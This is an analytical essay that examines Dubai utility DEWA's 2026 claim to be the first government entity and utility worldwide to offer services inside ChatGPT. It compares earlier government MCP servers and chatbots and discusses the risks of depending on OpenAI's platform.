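In February 2026 DEWA called itself the "first government entity and first utility worldwide" to offer its services inside ChatGPT. "Worldwide" could apply to both halves of the claim or only to the utility. On 8 February 2023, exactly three years before the ChatGPT app, DEWA announced that it would be the first utility globally, but only the first government entity in the UAE, to use ChatGPT's technology, according to the Dubai Media Office. Al Tayer kept the UAE limit in DEWA's *Ramas* (2024) when making a similar claim about using generative AI to answer customers. The 2026 claim omits that limit, perhaps on purpose or perhaps through loose drafting. Most readers would take the whole claim as worldwide, so it is fair to test it that way.

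The three claims are compatible because the first is about using a technology, the second about answering customers with it, and the third about offering services inside another company's chatbot. But DEWA made the 2023 claim before it had anything to demonstrate. Al-Monitor attributed that claim to DEWA and noted that the utility gave few specifics.

Press reports add little evidence about 2026. Menon's article stated the global first as fact in the headline but attributed it in the text with "DEWA says". Ibrahim's (2026) *UAE companies bring AI into everyday services as digital habits shift* and Middle East AI News' *DEWA becomes first utility worldwide on ChatGPT platform* both repeated the claim as fact, and neither mentioned any attempt to check it. But both replaced "AI platforms" with "the ChatGPT Apps Directory", which makes the claim much easier to defend.

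### First in the Apps Directory

OpenAI had no government body or utility among its launch partners and opened submissions in mid-December, so any rival had only a few weeks to offer its services in ChatGPT before DEWA did.

The directory was also still small. On 16 February, eight days after DEWA's announcement, the marketing agency ROAST counted 169 apps in the UK and 187 in the US. ROAST's *First of its kind 'ChatGPT App Tracker'* (2026) names TripAdvisor, Lowe's, Zillow, Experian and a few other private companies as examples, and DEWA appears in a picture of the tracker. With so few apps, an earlier government app would have been fairly easy to notice, but no report of one has turned up.

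That isn't proof, because ROAST counted apps in two countries and developers choose where their apps are available, so a ministry elsewhere could have released one only in its own country. The trackers' dates don't establish the order either, because App Tracker recorded DEWA's app more than two months late and could have been just as late with another. OpenAI must have the approval dates but has not published them.

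The claim to be the first utility is safer, because the other energy apps known to be in ChatGPT came later and don't belong to utilities. The Japanese company ENECHANGE released one in May 2026 that suggests electricity and gas plans based on a household's size and location, according to Washinmura's *ENECHANGE Launches ChatGPT App to Offer Personalized Electricity and Gas Plan Proposals* (2026). App Tracker added a plan-comparison app for Texas the same month. It shows estimated bills and contract terms but, according to Drio's *Texas Electricity Plans*, doesn't enrol anybody. In Britain, MoneySuperMarket added energy to its comparison app, as FinTech Global's *MoneySuperMarket adds energy comparison to ChatGPT app* reported.

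These companies earn money when households switch supplier, so they have a reason to be in a chatbot where people ask how to save money. Nobody in Dubai can switch away from DEWA, so its app has to help people deal with the supplier they already have. A power company in Texas or Japan could still build that kind of app.

### First "through AI platforms"

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which publishes federal laws and congressional documents, is the clearest counterexample to the wider claim. On 22 January 2026, 17 days before DEWA's announcement, it opened a public preview of an official MCP server that lets AI models directly search GovInfo, its document website. FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* describes the server as part of a larger effort that includes one from the US Census Bureau.

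India's statistics ministry also preceded DEWA, announcing a trial server three days earlier, on Thursday 5 February, according to MyInd's *NSO launches Beta MCP server to make government data AI-ready* (2026). The Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *eSankhyiki MCP Server* gives a single web address that people can use in Claude, ChatGPT or other chatbots. The server has four tools, which list the datasets, show what each one measures, explain the available filters and fetch the numbers. It began with seven statistical products, such as consumer prices and the labour force survey, and the ministry later extended it to 21, as The Statesman's *Model context protocol server introduced to link AI tools* reported.

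These servers weren't in the Apps Directory, so users had to set up the connection themselves, and DEWA could argue that few people outside universities and newsrooms would bother. That makes DEWA's service easier to use, but it doesn't make it the first. DEWA could also object that publishing data isn't the same as serving customers.

The point about data is weaker, because much of what DEWA announced, such as charger locations and opening hours, is also public information. If looking that up counts as a government service, so does looking up a federal law. GPO has the better case, since its main job is publishing documents, while DEWA mainly supplies electricity and water.

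If instead only personal services count, such as seeing a bill or getting a certificate, GPO and India drop out but Ukraine comes in. On 1 September 2025 it launched Diia.AI, an assistant on the government's online portal. Kyrychenko's *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal* (2025) reported that Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called it the first state-run AI agent in the world to provide services in a chat. *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (President of Ukraine, 2025) made the same claim. A user could type a request for an income certificate and receive the document. GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world's first government AI agent* noted that Estonia, Singapore and the UK already had government assistants, but that completing the service inside the chat was new.

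Diia.AI uses Google's Gemini model, according to *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025) from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. But people reach it through the state's own portal, so DEWA can say that it isn't on an outside platform. The same is true of TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government app, which has more than 1,100 public and private services. By October 2025, its AutoGov feature could renew licences and pay utility bills automatically, according to the emirate's Department of Government Enablement.

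Dubai had put services on outside platforms long before 2026, though. By January 2024 the Roads and Transport Authority's chatbot, Mahboub, offered more than 250 services through WhatsApp, including paying for parking, according to the Dubai Media Office's *RTA launches driving test appointment service*. WhatsApp arguably only carried the messages, since customers were talking to the authority's own bot. DEWA had also already made Rammas available on Amazon's Alexa, which is a stronger precedent because Alexa is another company's AI assistant and has to interpret what the customer says before Rammas can help. If Alexa counts as an AI platform, DEWA had been offering services through one for some time before it announced that it was the first to do so.

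| Version of the claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| First government entity in the Apps Directory | Probably true | No earlier one has come to light, and the directory was small |
| First utility in the Apps Directory | Very probably true | The other known energy apps are later and only compare plans |
| First government entity to offer services "through AI platforms" | False on an ordinary reading | GPO opened its server 17 days earlier |
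| First utility to do so | Unproven | No earlier rival has come to light, but the record for voice assistants is thin and DEWA was itself on Alexa |

DEWA may well have been the first public body to let people check their own accounts inside a general-purpose chatbot, though its own claim was less specific. None of the earlier examples let people do that.

### Who has followed

The clearest followers in the UAE are private companies. In April 2026 Yango, a ride-hailing company, launched a ChatGPT app in more than 25 countries. The app shows fares and arrival times in the chat and sends customers to Yango's app or website to book. Ibrahim grouped Yango with DEWA as part of a trend but named no other government body in the directory.

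Public bodies elsewhere have mostly connected data to AI assistants. Hamamoto describes the MCP server that Japan's Digital Agency has for its survey of administrative procedures, which contains about 75,000 records. The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *MCP Servers* covers more than 1,000 statistical tables, as well as data on foreign trade and job vacancies. Neither project has a clear launch date, so they don't help settle who was first. No other utility or government body is known to have put customer accounts in ChatGPT, though a small city or water company could have done so without press coverage.

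Governments have preferred their own assistants for personal services, and Ukraine's Diia.AI is the best documented. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used it and received over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. With about one certificate for every 33 users, most people probably only asked questions. DEWA has not published such figures for its app. Ukraine has since added Diia.AI to its phone app, where it can handle traffic fines and residency certificates, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile*.

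In August 2026 Malaysia brought back its MyGOV chatbot, which can retrieve personal government records. The technology site SoyaCincau tested it and found that it still got some basic answers wrong (*MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong*, 2026). Singapore began testing a chatbot for official information the same month. Its government stressed that the chatbot wouldn't replace helplines or the officers who speak to the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

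Other government services in the UAE are also adopting AI. Emirates 24|7's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) cites TAMM, Mahboub and licence renewals in the emirate of Ajman as examples of AI that performs tasks as well as answering questions. On 23 November the federal government unveiled Mira, an assistant for citizens and residents that should be available from March 2027 (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). DEWA has not announced a connection to Mira, but if the assistant eventually covers local utilities, DEWA's customers may be able to check their bills there too.

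Abu Dhabi has chosen OpenAI as a supplier, signing a series of agreements on government services and education after its crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026) reports that the emirate plans to make AI agents part of its workforce and hopes to cut processing times from days to minutes. Abu Dhabi is using OpenAI's technology within services it runs itself, whereas DEWA is offering services through an app that OpenAI owns. Abu Dhabi is also offering TAMM to other governments, as The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026) reported. A government that accepted would depend on Abu Dhabi, rather than a chatbot company, for its public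 app.

### A government's own chatbot

The United States launched the most prominent example of a government-owned chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It answers questions about federal benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, using more than 29,000 official sources. Google is its technology partner. Visitors can type or speak, and can upload a PDF from an agency and ask what it means (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). For now it only provides information, but the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027, and gives passports and Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people, as examples.

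| | DEWA's app in ChatGPT | America.gov at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Account access | Can look up what a customer owes | None |
| Reach | ChatGPT users who find and connect the app | Anybody who visits the website, with no account |
| Control | DEWA controls its data and tools, and OpenAI controls the rest | The government controls the site but relies on outside companies' models |
| Who answers for mistakes | Unclear, because DEWA supplies the data and ChatGPT writes the answer | The government, though it advises visitors to double-check |

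DEWA's app does more for an individual customer than America.gov, which can explain how early somebody may claim a pension but can't look up that person's pension. America.gov is safer for this reason, since visitors who don't identify themselves put much less private information at risk. The difference should shrink in 2027, when the site is due to add services such as passport renewal that require users to identify themselves. In TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government*, Schwartz found the site useful but thought those later services would require a lot more trust.

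America.gov and DEWA's app differ less in reach than they seem to. Anyone can use America.gov, but people have to know it exists and decide to go there. DEWA's customers may already be in ChatGPT, but they still have to know about the app and connect it. The American government has a big advantage because it can give orders to its agencies, while DEWA can't order OpenAI to show its app to anybody. *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the president directed all agencies to integrate their websites with America.gov. *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) describes the order slightly more narrowly, as covering many of the agencies' services. The administration wants the site to become the main portal for federal services, according to *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko,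 2026).

A government that owns its website can still depend on AI companies. America.gov uses Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI business. If Google raised its prices or withdrew a model, the government would have to find a replacement, and the answers might get worse for a while, but visitors would still find the same service at the same address. If OpenAI withdrew DEWA's app, ChatGPT would no longer have access to customers' bills.

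Responsibility for mistakes may be the most practical difference. Suppose a bill is due on 14 December but ChatGPT gives the date as 21 December. The customer pays late and complains to DEWA, whose records show that its server sent the right date. DEWA could reasonably blame ChatGPT, and OpenAI could reasonably reply that customers should check important information. DEWA has not said how it would treat such a complaint. The simplest fair rule would be for DEWA to waive any penalty when a customer can show the wrong answer in their chat, which would cost DEWA very little if such mistakes are rare.

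A government chatbot can make the same error, as the Malaysian test showed. But in that case the citizen has only one organisation to complain to, which can correct both the chatbot and the record.

### Depending on a private platform

The usual argument for DEWA's approach is that it reaches people through a service they already use. Customers who use ChatGPT don't need to download anything, and others can still use the website, the smartphone app or the phone. Nearly everybody in the UAE is online, and Ibrahim cited a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 97% of residents used AI for work, study or daily life. The study is better evidence than DEWA gave for its own claim about changing habits, but people who use AI for homework or emails may not want to use it for electricity bills.

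A stronger argument is that people will ask chatbots about public services whether or not governments take part, and will get worse answers if governments don't. Fellows in a US government technology programme tested chatbots on two federal datasets, one on spending and one on local health. ChatGPT and Gemini initially answered 0% of the spending questions and 2.1% of the health questions correctly. With MCP servers connected, accuracy rose to 95% across both datasets, FedScoop reported. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for the share of adults in a Massachusetts county who slept too little, without finding it. With the server, it found the figure immediately.

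Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, and newer ones are much better at finding things for themselves, so the gap has probably narrowed. The result also applies better to DEWA's public information than to private balances, which ChatGPT can't look up without the app.

The argument against is that OpenAI decides almost everything except what DEWA's server returns. It sets the rules, chooses which apps to promote, and can remove an app without notice. ROAST's *Featured Apps* found that the directory usually featured between 10 and 16 apps, which OpenAI appeared to select by hand. A public utility competes for those places with companies such as Airtable, a database software company, and OpenAI has no duty to give Dubai's water customers priority.

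OpenAI also controls the timetable. In *App submission stuck in Review since Dec 20*, a thread on its developer forum, developers who had submitted apps in December complained that they were still waiting without an update. These were only a handful of complaints from the first weeks of a new system, and DEWA evidently passed review in good time. But a government that promised a service by a certain date would depend on OpenAI to meet it.

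OpenAI also changes the product. It replaced the whole directory five months after DEWA's launch, and it makes smaller changes more often. In July 2026 it began phasing out one setting that hid tools from the model and told developers to use another, and in August it introduced new options for handling logins. It kept the existing login method working for servers that hadn't changed, so this looks more like ordinary maintenance than a serious burden, but DEWA still has to keep somebody available to do it on OpenAI's schedule.

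How much this matters depends on what else customers can use. If OpenAI removed the app, customers could still check their balance on DEWA's website, so the harm would be slight. For balance enquiries and chargers, the benefits are probably modest too, but they seem to justify the dependence. The dependence would matter more if DEWA closed its phone line because most people had moved to ChatGPT, or if customers could report emergencies such as a burst water main only through ChatGPT. It could also grow without any such decision, because after ten years of asking ChatGPT, many customers might no longer know their DEWA password.

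### Whether DEWA is on any other platform

DEWA has a partial answer to the worry about depending on OpenAI. In February it described its framework as a way to deliver services through "global platforms", including ChatGPT. A utility with apps in several chatbots could lose one without losing most of the customers who reach it through chatbots, and could more easily object to a platform's rules.

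Ten months later, ChatGPT is still the only general-purpose chatbot for which DEWA has announced an app of this kind, although Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all support MCP. So the plural in "AI platforms" describes a plan, unless DEWA is counting Alexa and the other places where it has put Rammas.

Adding other chatbots would be fairly easy technically. Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation linked to the non-profit Linux Foundation in December 2025, so no single chatbot company owns the standard. India's statistics server already works in several chatbots from one address, and DEWA could probably do the same for charger locations within weeks. Bills would take longer, because DEWA would have to test the login with each chatbot, satisfy each company's rules, and tell customers where another copy of their balance might end up.
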